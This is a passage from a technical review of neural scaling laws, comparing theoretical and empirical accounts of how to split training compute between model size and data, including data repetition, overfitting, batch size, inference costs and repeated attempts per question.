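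N* ∝ C^(1/(1+q))

excess loss ∝ C^(−(2q−1)/(1+q))

With q = 0.8, the best model size grows as C^0.56 and the number of updates as C^0.44, so updates per neuron fall as the compute budget C rises. In simulations with 1,024 teacher neurons, the loss along the frontier fell slightly faster than the predicted C^(−1/3). Ren and colleagues attribute this to the finite number of directions.

Those simulations used gradient descent on the exact average loss, which has no sampling noise. With real examples, noise can prevent a neuron from learning a weak direction unless the learning rate is small. The group's theorem requires a rate proportional to k^(−q) for direction k, so learning that direction takes k^(2q) updates instead of k^q. Balancing size against training time under this rule gives N* ∝ C^(1/(1+2q)). For q = 0.8, the size exponent falls from 0.56 to 0.38, and the number of updates per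 neuron rises with the budget instead of falling. The target and the network are the same in both calculations, so the learning-rate rule alone determines whether extra compute should go mainly into size or into training.

*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same data exponent, 1 − 1/(2q), for two kinds of shallow network fitted to noisy examples with suitable weight decay. The paper analyses the best weights for a given dataset but not the training that finds them, so its results do not give a compute-optimal model size.

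### Overlapping features

In all of these models, a student can hold about as many features or skills as it has parameters or neurons. A language model can represent more features than the width of its internal state (the number of values passed between its layers) by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others.

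In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained small networks to compress a long list of features into a narrow internal state and then recover it. They used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, a network represented only the most common features, and its loss was the total frequency of the rest. When the k-th most common feature had frequency k^(−(1+a)), the loss fell as width^(−a), as in the parity model.

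With strong overlap, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of frequency distributions, including some that were not power laws. This is because the squared overlap between two random directions in an m-dimensional space averages 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. When the frequencies fell very steeply, the exponent again depended on the data.

The same study fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to four families of open language models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accepts this as support for an account of the model's output layer, but not as proof of what limits the whole network. A stronger test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

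Superposition may also affect training speed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, gave a student 1,024 features and an internal state of width K. Without overlap, the student learned the features one after another, and the data determined the time exponent, which was about 0.09 in one case. With overlap, random mixing made the student learn them all at similar speeds, and the exponent was close to 1 for every distribution tested. This lasted only through the middle of training, after which the narrow internal state stopped further progress. The group has not derived the exponent of 1.

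Chen and colleagues measured a compute-optimal frontier for one distribution, with K between 32 and 1,024. Compute was t × K², because the student trains a matrix of K² parameters. The best width grew as about C^0.27, so the number of parameters grew as about C^0.54 and the number of updates as about C^0.46. This is close to equal growth, but they describe the fit as preliminary. A simple sum of an inverse-time term and an inverse-width term would instead give a width exponent of 1/3 and a parameter exponent of 2/3, because the two terms would balance at t ∝ K.

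### The case for fixed exponents

In most of these models, the data determine the exponents. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore propose that three general mechanisms instead fix the exponents for current language models, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the coefficients.

The first mechanism concerns training time. A language model turns scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. To make a confident prediction, the model needs large differences between the scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, analyse a single softmax layer whose scores have a typical spread z. When z is large but still well below the spread needed for the correct probabilities, the loss is proportional to 1/z and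 its slope to 1/z². Gradient descent then increases z at a speed proportional to 1/z², so z³ grows in proportion to time, and

excess loss ∝ 1/z ∝ time^(−1/3)

Time here means the sum of the learning rates over the run. The derivation assumes confident predictions and training that roughly follows the gradient, but not a power law in the data.

The other two mechanisms concern model size. Superposition makes one part of the loss inversely proportional to width. Another part is inversely proportional to depth, the number of layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes this to most layers making similar small corrections that reduce error by averaging, but does not rule out other explanations. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) investigates nonlinear attention as the source of this similarity, because earlier theory for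 linear attention had tied the depth exponent to the data.

With a constant learning rate and batch size, training time is proportional to the number of tokens. Adding the three parts then gives

excess loss = P/width + Q/depth + B × D^(−1/3)

A large transformer has about 12 × width² × depth parameters. For a given N, the first two terms have the smallest sum when the ratio of width to depth is P/(2Q). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and the two terms combine into A × N^(−1/3), where A depends on P and Q. With the usual cost formula, C = 6ND, the balance condition gives

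D*/N* = (B/A)³

N* and D* both grow as C^(1/2), and the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6).

This gives a reason for the second premise of the fixed-ratio argument, that the size and data exponents are equal. The ratio still depends on the coefficients, which depend on the data and the optimiser. The exponents are equal only if width and depth grow together. If developers increased only the width, the size term would fall as N^(−1/2) and the best model size would grow as C^0.4, until the limited depth prevented further progress.

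### Evidence on each side

Liu and Gore fitted the formula, with its exponents fixed, to the Pythia models (eight public language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters), the recovered Chinchilla runs and the Farseer runs. It described all three well. When they let the time exponent vary for four of the Pythia models, the fitted values were between 0.31 and 0.37. The predicted loss exponent of 0.167 lies between the 0.15 from Hoffmann's printed constants and the 0.18 from Besiroglu's refit.

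The time exponent has the strongest support, although each Pythia fit also had to estimate the loss at which that model would level off, and an error in that estimate shifts the exponent. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. The Pythia models cover a limited range of shapes, and in the Farseer models depth grows in exact proportion to width, so the effects of width and depth cannot be separated there. A sum of separate terms cannot reproduce the interaction between model size and data that Videau's group found in the Farseer runs. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to become minor in large, well-trained models.

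The main evidence that data do set the exponents comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured two properties of a text collection. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−u), and the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as n^(−v) when a model can use the previous n tokens. In a sample of D tokens, chance produces correlations of about D^(−1/2), which hide any weaker real ones. A model can therefore learn to use about D^(1/(2u)) previous tokens, and

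excess loss ∝ D^(−v/(2u))

For TinyStories, a collection of generated children's stories, the measured values were u = 0.88 and v = 0.325, which give a predicted data exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of transformers trained on each collection followed these predictions over most of the range tested. This is a demanding test because the exponents were not fitted to those losses.

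The theory does not cover model size, so it does not give a compute-optimal allocation on its own. If the size exponent were 1/3, the best model size would grow as C^0.36 for the stories and C^0.30 for the articles, much more slowly than the square root of compute. But Cagnetta and colleagues set up their experiments so that only data limited the loss, and even with their largest datasets, the models could use only a few tens of previous tokens. It is unclear whether the relation holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

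Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts could be right at different stages of training. The exponent would depend on the data early on, while predictions are still uncertain, and the one-third law would apply once they became confident. Their mechanism doesn't apply to the solvable models trained on squared error, because those have no softmax. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* lists feature learning and data preprocessing as things that can change an exponent, and the theories in the last section add the optimiser. But Liu and Gore cite Muon, which appears to speed up language-model training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same.

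Measured exponents alone cannot decide between the two accounts, because the feature-learning model of Bordelon's group, with b = 5/3 and s = 0.2, has exactly the exponents that Liu and Gore derive: 1/3 for size, 1/3 for time, 1/2 for allocation and 1/6 for loss. The accounts differ over what happens when the data change. The Apple study found similar best ratios for all 11 of its web datasets, which fits fixed exponents, but selections of English web text may have similar statistics anyway. The allocation exponent of 0.69 for models of molecules written as text is harder to reconcile with a universal law, although the flat minimum makes that estimate uncertain. A direct test would train the same architecture, with the same tuning, on texts whose correlations fall at clearly different rates, and continue until the predictions were confident enough for the one-third law to apply.

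## The optimum when no training algorithm is specified

In the solvable models, the best model size depends on the training algorithm. One way to remove this dependence is to replace the algorithm with an ideal learner, which draws every conclusion the data support. Only model size and the amount of data then limit the loss, so information alone might determine the best balance between them.

Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated an optimum of this kind for a two-layer network. They simplified the argument in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024). Both papers conclude that model size and data should grow in proportion, apart from logarithmic factors.

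### A limited network and an ideal learner

The teacher is a network that takes a list of d random numbers as input and has infinitely many hidden units, each of which responds to one direction in the input. The teacher adds up the units' outputs with fixed weights, turns the sum into a probability, and labels the input 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. Only about K of the units have substantial weight, so the constant K sets the teacher's complexity.

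The learner can use only W hidden units, which gives it about N = dW parameters. Jeon and Van Roy could not work out which network SGD would find, so they specified one. They draw W units at random from the teacher, with larger-weight units more likely to be drawn, round each unit's direction to a limited precision, and average the outputs. The ideal learner does not know which units were drawn. It starts with the correct probability for every network this procedure could produce and updates those probabilities exactly after each example.

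The ideal learner's excess loss consists of the approximation error of the W-unit network, which Jeon and Van Roy call misspecification error, and the estimation error from having too little data to identify that network. The 2022 paper also defines an inferential error, the gap between a trained network's actual predictions and the best predictions its parameters would support. This gap is zero for the ideal learner. Jeon and Van Roy say they lack the theoretical tools to analyse it for real networks, so their calculation leaves out any loss that SGD adds this way.

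The 2024 paper proves a general bound:

excess loss ≤ I/D + misspecification error

I is the information that the finite network contains about the teacher, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). The first term follows because, under cross-entropy, the learner's extra loss on each example from not knowing the network equals the information that example reveals about the network. All D examples together cannot reveal more than I, so the extra loss averages at most I/D over the whole run. The same bound holds for the extra loss at the end of the run if more data never makes the predictions worse on average, which the 2022 paper assumes.

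### Why size and data grow together

Averaging W random draws gives an error that shrinks as 1/W, and Jeon and Van Roy bound the misspecification error by about 3K/W. The estimation error depends on how many different units the draws contain. Because a few units carry most of the weight, the same ones keep coming up, and the expected number of distinct units is at most

K × ln(1 + W/K)

With K = 16, a thousand draws contain at most about 66 distinct units on average, and a million draws at most about 177. Each distinct unit takes d numbers to describe, so the information I is roughly proportional to d and K but grows only logarithmically with W. Written in terms of N, the bound is

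excess loss ≤ dK × (3/N + ℓ/(2D))

where ℓ = ln(1 + W/K) × (ln(36eKD) + (2/d) × ln(2W)) and e is about 2.718.

If ℓ were constant, the bound at a fixed product ND would be lowest where 3/N = ℓ/(2D), which gives

D/N = ℓ/6

If ℓ were constant, N and D would both grow as the square root of C. But ℓ grows slowly, so the theorem holds only up to logarithmic factors. The constants in the bound are loose, so ℓ/6 is not a prediction of the best ratio.

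The factor dK multiplies both terms, so the complexity of the data affects the allocation only through ℓ. For large budgets, the 2022 paper simplifies the result to

N* ∝ √C / ln(√C/(dK))

D* ∝ √C × ln(√C/(dK))

A larger d or K makes the logarithm smaller, so more of the budget should go into the model. With d = K = 16 and a budget of 2^50, or about 10^15, quadrupling the input dimension raises the best model size by 13% and lowers the best ratio of data to parameters by 22%. Jeon and Van Roy suggest that language models that read longer text might similarly need more of the budget to go into the model. A 13% change in model size would be very hard to detect near a flat minimum.

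The logarithm also makes the best ratio change with the compute budget. In the same example, a thousand times more compute raises the ratio by about two thirds. Fitting a power law over that range would give an allocation exponent of about 0.46, which is within the spread of published estimates for language models.

### The minimum of a bound and the minimum of the error

An upper bound says that the loss is no higher than some value. The size that minimises the bound need not minimise the loss, and Jeon and Van Roy's own comparison with earlier work illustrates the problem. Andrew Barron's bounds from the 1990s for two-layer networks have a similar size term, but their estimation error grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Minimising their sum at a fixed product ND gives

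N* ∝ C^(1/3), D* ∝ C^(2/3)

A 2019 bound by Weinan E, Chao Ma and Lei Wu leads to the same unequal growth through a different derivation. Jeon and Van Roy reject this allocation because it conflicts with their experiments. They suggest that Barron's estimation bound is loose, or that SGD needs fewer examples than the method Barron analysed. But if they use experiments to choose which bound to trust, the evidence for equal growth comes from those experiments rather than from the bounds.

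Their own bound is also loose for this teacher, if the learner may use any network with W units. A better network would copy W of the teacher's units with their exact weights instead of averaging random draws. Suppose that it copies the first W distinct units that repeated draws turn up. The weights fall off so fast that the expected squared error, which also limits the excess loss, is

½ × (K/(K+2))^W

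With K = 16 and W = 160, this is about 3 × 10^(−9), whereas 3K/W is 0.3. An ideal learner that could choose such networks would need to widen its model only in proportion to the logarithm of D, so almost all extra compute should go into data. The linear relation therefore comes from the particular finite network that Jeon and Van Roy posit, not from a limit on what a network of a given size can represent. They conjecture that their bound is tight to within logarithmic factors. That may be true for the learner they analyse, but the linear relation need not hold for all learners.

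In 2022, Jeon and Van Roy tested experimentally whether ordinary training behaves the same way. They generated data from 78 random teachers with d = K = 16, using 4,096 hidden units to stand in for infinitely many. For nine budgets between 2^18 and 2^26, they tried different combinations of width and number of examples, and trained ten networks for each combination with Adam. On logarithmic axes, the best model size plotted against the best amount of data had a slope close to 1 at the larger budgets, but a single straight line did not fit the whole range.

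This direct evidence from trained networks supports equal growth for this kind of data, but the fit behind the slope of 1 covers only an eightfold range of compute. With K or d raised to 64, and only 20 teachers, the results were "marginally less convincing", which the paper says could be due to noise. Each network also went through its data up to 500 times instead of once, and the experimenters kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation data. The networks learned from exact label probabilities instead of random 0s and 1s, which removed much of the noise that makes estimation hard.

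### What an ideal learner would cost

Jeon and Van Roy set the compute budget equal to the product of model size and data. This is a reasonable count for SGD, but they stipulate it for the ideal learner. A brute-force version of that learner would have to weigh every candidate network against the data, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of distinct units and with d. Jeon and Van Roy acknowledge that they place no limit on computation beyond the choice of N and D. They cite their earlier experiments with Yifan Zhu as evidence that SGD comes close to the ideal learner's performance. If that is right in general, the product is a reasonable measure of the compute needed for nearly ideal learning. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) extends the theory to a learner that starts from the wrong probabilities, and the relation between parameters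 and data is again linear.

How much the stipulation matters depends on the alternative. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* uses a different cost for students trained to completion:

C = ND × min(N, D)

The best amount of data still grows as N^(1+a), where N is the model size and a measures how quickly the features become rarer. But the best model size and the best amount of data both grow more slowly with compute, C. The best model size grows as C^(1/(3+a)) instead of C^(1/(2+a)), so with a = 1, a thousand times more compute makes the best model about 5.6 times as large instead of 10 times.

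If the compute required is a product of powers of N and D, the relation between the best N and the best D is the same whatever those powers are, up to constant factors. The relation changes if compute grows exponentially with model size. For example, if the loss is 1/N + 1/D and the compute is D × e^N, the best D grows as N² instead of N. Equal growth for an ideal learner therefore depends on finding a way to carry out its inference without compute that grows exponentially with N.

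### Unequal growth without SGD

The general bound also suggests what to expect from other kinds of data. Suppose that the misspecification error falls as N^(−x) and the information in the finite model grows as N^g. The excess loss is then about

N^(−x) + N^g/D

and at a fixed product ND it is lowest when

D ∝ N^(g+x)

In Jeon and Van Roy's network, x = 1 and, ignoring logarithmic factors, g = 0. If each added parameter is instead another independent number to estimate, g = 1 and the best amount of data must grow faster than the model. The data term then depends on N, which contradicts the first premise of the argument for a fixed ratio.

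Nguyen and Barbier (2026) study a similar case in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*. Their teacher is also a two-layer network, but its output weights follow a power law, with the j-th unit having weight j^(−β) for β above 1/2. The labels contain noise. The ideal learner knows everything about the teacher except the directions its units respond to.

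It can recover the j-th direction only once the signal from that unit, (D/d) × j^(−2β), exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold, no method can learn anything about that direction. As the dataset grows, the learner therefore acquires the directions one at a time, and the number within its reach is proportional to

(D/d)^(1/(2β))

Each learned direction adds an error of about d/D, and each unlearned one adds about j^(−2β). With β = 1, learning ten times as many directions takes a hundred times as much data.

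Nguyen and Barbier propose the number of learnable directions as a guide to the best width for a student. They trained students with Adam on data from a teacher with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs. Test error rose when the student was wider than a critical width. Students close to the predicted width followed the ideal learner's power laws, except that about 5% of the weakest directions remained unlearned at large data sizes. The theory comes from a heuristic argument in statistical physics, and it agrees well with simulations.

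They leave compute-optimal scaling to future work, but their error terms imply an allocation if the cost is ND. A student of width W has an error of about W^(1−2β) from unlearned directions and Wd/D from learned ones, so at fixed d the best model size grows as

N* ∝ C^(1/(1+2β))

With β = 1, the optimal model size grows as C^(1/3) and data grow as C^(2/3). Ren and colleagues' theorem for SGD led to the same exponents, so for this kind of teacher, a better algorithm would not make model size and data grow at the same rate.

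Another information-theoretic account does find equal growth. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat learning as decoding an error-correcting code. Each text involves several concepts, and the learner can pick up a concept from a text only if it already knows all the others in it, so each new concept can make more texts usable. The number of concepts the model can hold is proportional to N, and the aim is to learn as many as possible within a budget of 6ND. The share of concepts learned approaches zero if the number of texts per concept does, but if that number grows without limit, the learner already knows nearly every concept it can hold, and a larger model would learn more. The best ratio of texts to concepts is therefore constant.

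The result depends on every concept being equally likely to appear in a text. Rare concepts would need much more data, as in the sparse-feature model. Nayak and Varshney also leave out training time and maximise the number of concepts learned instead of minimising the loss.

The table compares the allocations for learners that use their data fully, assuming compute equals ND. The rows for random features use the exponents b and s from the earlier sections.

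| Model | Growth of data with size | Size exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and Van Roy: a few dominant units | D ∝ N, up to logarithms | 1/2 |
| Nayak and Varshney: equally common concepts | D ∝ N | 1/2 |
| Random features, no label noise | D ∝ N | 1/2 |
| Sparse features | D ∝ N^(1+a) | 1/(2+a) |
| Random features, noisy labels | D ∝ N^(1+bs) | 1/(2+bs) |
| Nguyen and Barbier: power-law weights | D ∝ N^(2β) | 1/(1+2β) |

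For random features, the unequal growth under SGD has two possible causes. Without label noise, it comes from the algorithm, because one pass of SGD learns far fewer features than an ideal learner could from the same data. With noisy labels, even an ideal learner needs more data per parameter as models grow. On targets with s above 1 − 1/b, well-tuned SGD has the same optimal allocation as the ideal learner. On harder targets, SGD learns too slowly to use all the information in its data, which lowers the size exponent further.

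## Scarce data and costs other than training compute

The argument for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters assumes that cost is proportional to ND (the third premise) and that fresh data never run out (the fifth). In practice, developers run short of data, work to deadlines and pay to run their models after training. These constraints change which choices are feasible, and the optimum is still the feasible choice with the lowest loss.

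### How often data can repeat

Suppose a developer has U distinct examples. The number processed, D, is U times the number of passes, so the developer now chooses N, U and the number of passes separately. The question is whether the model learns as much from a repeated example as from a fresh one.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, answer this for the random-feature model with noisy labels. As in a single pass, a large enough student learns about D^(1/b) features in D updates, and the rest leave a loss of about D^(−s). Noise behaves differently. Each learned feature adds an error of about 1/U, because every pass contains the same noisy labels and further passes can't average the noise away. Repeated examples are as good as fresh ones until this error catches up with the loss from unlearned features:

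D^(1/b)/U = D^(−s)

Solving for D and dividing by U gives the useful number of passes, up to constants and logarithms:

passes = U^(b/(1+bs) − 1)

With b = 2 and s = 0.25, the exponent for the number of useful passes is 1/3, so about 100 passes are useful with a million examples and about 1,000 with a billion. The best loss then falls as U^(−0.33), compared with U^(−0.25) for a single pass, and simulations with these values gave similar exponents. More passes are useful for harder targets. When s reaches 1 − 1/b, the exponent for the number of passes is zero, and for easier targets one well-tuned pass achieves the best rate.

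On hard targets, repeating data does not change the best model size or number of updates, but it reduces the number of distinct examples needed, which grows as C^((1+bs)/(1+b)) instead of C^(b/(1+b)). In the same example, training optimally with a thousand times more compute takes 100 times as many updates but only 32 times as many distinct examples.

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, measure the value of repetition by the effective reuse rate, the factor by which a dataset would have to grow for one pass over it to match the loss from several passes over the original. The rate at first equals the number of passes, then levels off at a value that depends on the data.

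In one of their models, labels contain no noise but some features are rare. If the k-th feature appears in a fraction k^(−3.5) of examples, U examples contain only about U^(1/3.5) distinct features. Rarer features are also weaker in this model, so SGD takes about k^4.5 updates to learn the k-th one. Further passes help until SGD has learned every feature in the data, which takes about U^(4.5/3.5) updates, or U^0.29 passes. The fitted exponent in their simulation was 0.28.

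The limit grows much more slowly if the data have a fixed number of features, all with substantial variance. With a constant learning rate, the error is then about log(U)/U after a single pass and about 1/U after many, so repetition reduces the error by at most a factor of about log U. A decaying learning rate removes most of the inefficiency from the first pass, so repetition can then reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

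To test language models, Yan's group trained a model of 300 million parameters for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and compared it with one pass over 200 billion. Up to about five passes, repeated tokens were nearly as good as fresh ones. The group then found the number of passes at which the reuse rate fell to 75% of the number of passes. It fitted this as

passes = 0.80 × log(U in billions) + 5.21

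With natural logarithms, that is about 4 passes for 200 million tokens and 6 for 2 billion. In an earlier empirical formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, the value of repeated passes does not depend on the size of the dataset. Four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh data, and any number of passes is worth at most 16.4. Yan's group found a clear but slight dependence on dataset size, and the datasets span only a factor of ten.

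The fifth premise can therefore be weaker. If the fixed ratio requires a few times more tokens than the developer has, repeating the available tokens gives almost the same result as using new ones, as long as the ratio counts all tokens processed, including repeats.

### A largest useful model

In the random-feature model above, adding parameters does no harm even when data are scarce, because SGD limits how many features the student learns. Networks that train for many passes can overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of their training examples and do worse on new data. *Practical Scaling Laws* adds a term for this. Its difficulty H is

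H = A × N^(−x) + B × D^(−y) + F × N^p × U^(−q)

and the predicted loss is

L = E + (L0 − E) × H/(1 + H)

L0 is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, which for language models is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The loss always rises with H, so the best model is the one with the lowest H. L is the lowest held-out loss reached during the run, so the overfitting term describes harm that remains even if the developer stops training at the best moment.

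With unlimited compute, the middle term of H vanishes. Setting the slope of the other two to zero gives the best size:

N_max = (x × A × U^q / (p × F))^(1/(x+p))

When the amount of training data is fixed, a model smaller than the best size has too little capacity. In a larger model, overfitting increases the error more than the extra capacity reduces it, and no amount of further training helps. For handwritten digits, the best size for 60,000 training images appeared to be about 250,000 parameters.

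With a finite budget, D = C/N in units of six operations, and the balance condition gains a term:

x × A × N^(−x) = y × B × D^(−y) + p × F × N^p × U^(−q)

The paper's example uses Hoffmann's printed exponents and illustrative constants for overfitting. For a billion distinct tokens, they give approximately these sizes:

| Operations | Best size with a billion distinct tokens | Best size with unlimited fresh data |
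|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^18 | 97 million | 180 million |
| 6 × 10^20 | 235 million | 1.4 billion |
| 6 × 10^22 | 330 million | 12 billion |
| Unlimited | 370 million | Unlimited |

With more compute, the best model is therefore smaller than the fixed ratio recommends, and a developer who has followed that ratio past the maximum size, N_max, should shrink the model. The paper also remarks that added compute eventually requires shrinking the model. If this means that the best size itself falls, the paper's equations don't support it. As compute grows, the undertraining term shrinks and the best size keeps rising towards N_max.

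The best model size falls when data become more expensive. The paper also considers a budget that covers both data and compute, and the table shows its example for a total budget equivalent to 10^22 operations.

| Price of a distinct token, in operations | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Passes | Loss | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
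| 10^10 | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^12 | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10^13 | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

The first two rows reach the same loss, so at the price the paper assigns to web text, buying more data works about as well as repeating existing data. The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the invented overfitting constants. In tests on nine sets of training runs, the law predicted held-out losses better than five competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons. This supports the law's general shape, but its constants are specific to a training procedure, including the regularisation (any measure that discourages overfitting).

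### Better regularisation removes the maximum

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much the training procedure matters when data is fixed at 200 million tokens of web text and compute is unlimited. A standard recipe led to the overfitting that the law describes. Too many passes over the data raised the loss of a model with 300 million parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion did worse than one with 600 million even when the researchers tuned the number of passes for each.

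They then tuned weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The largest models needed a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. With these settings, the loss fell steadily with size over the whole range from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 × (N in billions)^(−1.02)

This is like setting p to zero in the overfitting law. The shortage of data still raises the loss, but by an amount that no longer grows with model size, so there is no longer a largest useful size. The finite optimum therefore depended on the training recipe as well as the dataset.

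Training several models was also a better use of the extra compute than making one model larger. Kim's group trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same tokens and averaged their scores for the next token. Three of them together reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table compares the lowest losses for 200 million tokens.

| Recipe | Lowest loss |
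|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 |
| One regularised model, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need about 5.2 times as much data to reach the last figure. The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes and ensembles of up to five models, but the largest ensemble the group trained already matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much data.

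This reverses the result for random features, where one large student beats many small ones. Kim's group points to a theory in which the data can be classified by any of several features, a network trained alone tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Random-feature students can't differ in this way because their features are fixed.

When data is scarce, a developer can choose the size of the final model separately from the amount of compute spent on training, so the final model need not be large. In one experiment, a single 300-million-parameter model was trained on the original data mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original data alone.

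### Deadlines and batch size

Compute is the number of operations in a training run, but a developer may care more about how long the run takes. Updates have to happen one after another, while machines can process the examples within a batch in parallel. Given enough machines, the duration depends mainly on the number of updates, t, while compute depends mainly on the number of tokens, D, which is t times the batch size in tokens.

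A formula from 2018 by McCandlish and colleagues, which Schaipp (2026) discusses in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, relates the updates and tokens needed to reach a given loss:

(t/t_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

Here t_min is the smallest possible number of updates, which requires enormous batches, and D_min is the smallest possible number of tokens, which requires tiny ones. The critical batch size is D_min/t_min. Solving the formula shows what each batch size costs:

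| Batch size relative to critical | Tokens relative to D_min | Updates relative to t_min |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.1 | 11 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times | 11 | 1.1 |

Doubling the batch size nearly halves training time with little extra compute when the batch is well below the critical size, but it nearly doubles the compute and saves almost no time when the batch is well above it. If the only goal is to minimize the total number of operations, the smallest batch is best.

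The random-feature model leads to the same preference for plain SGD. Chen, Zhou and Zhou (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression*, derive the excess loss for one pass with noisy labels. For a constant batch size and s below 1, it is, without constants and logarithms,

N^(−bs) + (ηt)^(−s) + min(N, (ηt)^(1/b))/D

where η is the peak learning rate. With D fixed, t is D divided by the batch size, so the loss depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through their ratio. A batch of one can match any larger batch by using a proportionally lower learning rate. The reverse fails once the larger batch would need a learning rate above the stability limit. A batch of one is therefore never worse, apart from the constants and logarithms, and sometimes it is better.

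For targets with s above 1 − 1/b, moderate batches do not slow learning. In the earlier example with b = 1.25, s = 0.4 and a million noisy examples, the best learning rate for single examples was about a tenth of the maximum. Batches of ten at the maximum rate should do about as well in 100,000 updates as single examples do in a million. For harder targets, the best rate for single examples is already the highest stable one, so any larger batch slows learning.

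Language models trained with AdamW behave differently, since their best batch size is well above one and grows with the number of tokens. Schaipp therefore proposes a law with separate terms for the batch size in tokens, M, and the number of updates:

L = E + A × N^(−x) + P × M^(−u) + Q × t^(−v)

It resembles a theoretical bound for a family of methods that includes signSGD, in which one term falls with the batch size and another with the number of updates. For a fixed number of tokens, D = M × t, and the same calculation that divides compute between size and data gives

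M* ∝ D^(v/(u+v))

At the best batch size, the last two terms combine into a single power of D, and the law reduces to Hoffmann's additive form.

Schaipp fitted the law to 246 results from a large public set of training runs and found a best batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566. That is about 300,000 tokens for a run of 10 billion tokens and 1.1 million for a run of 100 billion. An earlier direct fit to the best batch sizes in the same dataset gave an exponent of 0.571. Other published exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69, so the growth is better established than its rate. *Power Lines* (2025) also finds that both the best and the critical batch sizes grow as powers of D and don't depend on N. The exact choice matters little, because batch sizes within a range spanning about a factor of four waste no more than 5% of the compute.

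If a deadline limits the number of updates, the only way to train on more tokens is to use larger batches. Under the three-term law, increasing batch size alone lowers the loss less than increasing both batch size and the number of updates, so more of any added compute should go into a larger model. This holds only if there are enough machines to run the larger model's updates as fast as the smaller model's.

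The law is less reliable for choosing the model size. When fitted to Schaipp's data, it implies that the best size grows as C^0.37. The additive law, fitted to the runs with the best batch sizes, implies C^0.67. The three-term fit also gave an irreducible loss of about zero, which is impossible for real text.

### The cost of running the model

After training, a model runs only the forward pass, at about 2N operations per token. If it serves R tokens over its lifetime, the total cost is

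6ND + 2NR

The third premise now fails, because cost is no longer proportional to ND. Adding 1% more parameters raises the cost of both training and use, while adding 1% more training tokens raises only the cost of training. At the optimum, the gain from each must be in proportion to what it costs, so the balance condition becomes

x × A × N^(−x) = y × B × D^(−y) × (1 + R/(3D))

The bracket is the total cost divided by the training cost. Parameters must now bring a larger gain to justify their cost, which means a smaller model trained on more tokens. If the exponents are equal, the best ratio is

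D/N = (B/A)^(1/x) × (1 + R/(3D))^(1/x)

The power 1/x makes the effect large. Suppose that both exponents are 0.35, the training-only optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, and the model will process three times as many tokens in use as in training. Training and use then take the same amount of compute, so the bracket is 2 and the best ratio rises to about 145 tokens per parameter.

This model has 44% of the parameters of the training-only optimum for the same loss and trains on 3.2 times as many tokens. Training it takes 40% more compute, but its total lifetime cost is 33% lower. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters is also no longer constant across budgets unless the number of tokens served grows in proportion to the number used in training.

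### Several attempts at each question

The calculation above treats the amount of use as fixed. But a smaller model can make more attempts at a question with the same compute, which changes how well it does. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) add the number of attempts, k, to the quantities being chosen. They credit Sardana and colleagues (2023) with including the compute for running the model, but only for a single attempt per question.

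The measure of success, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 7% of the time succeeds on 13.5% of questions when it has two attempts, so it does better than a model twice its size that is right 10% of the time and has one attempt.

Roberts and colleagues set separate limits on training, 6ND, and on each token position generated across the attempts, 2Nk. One of their two approaches extends the additive law to the negative logarithm of pass@k:

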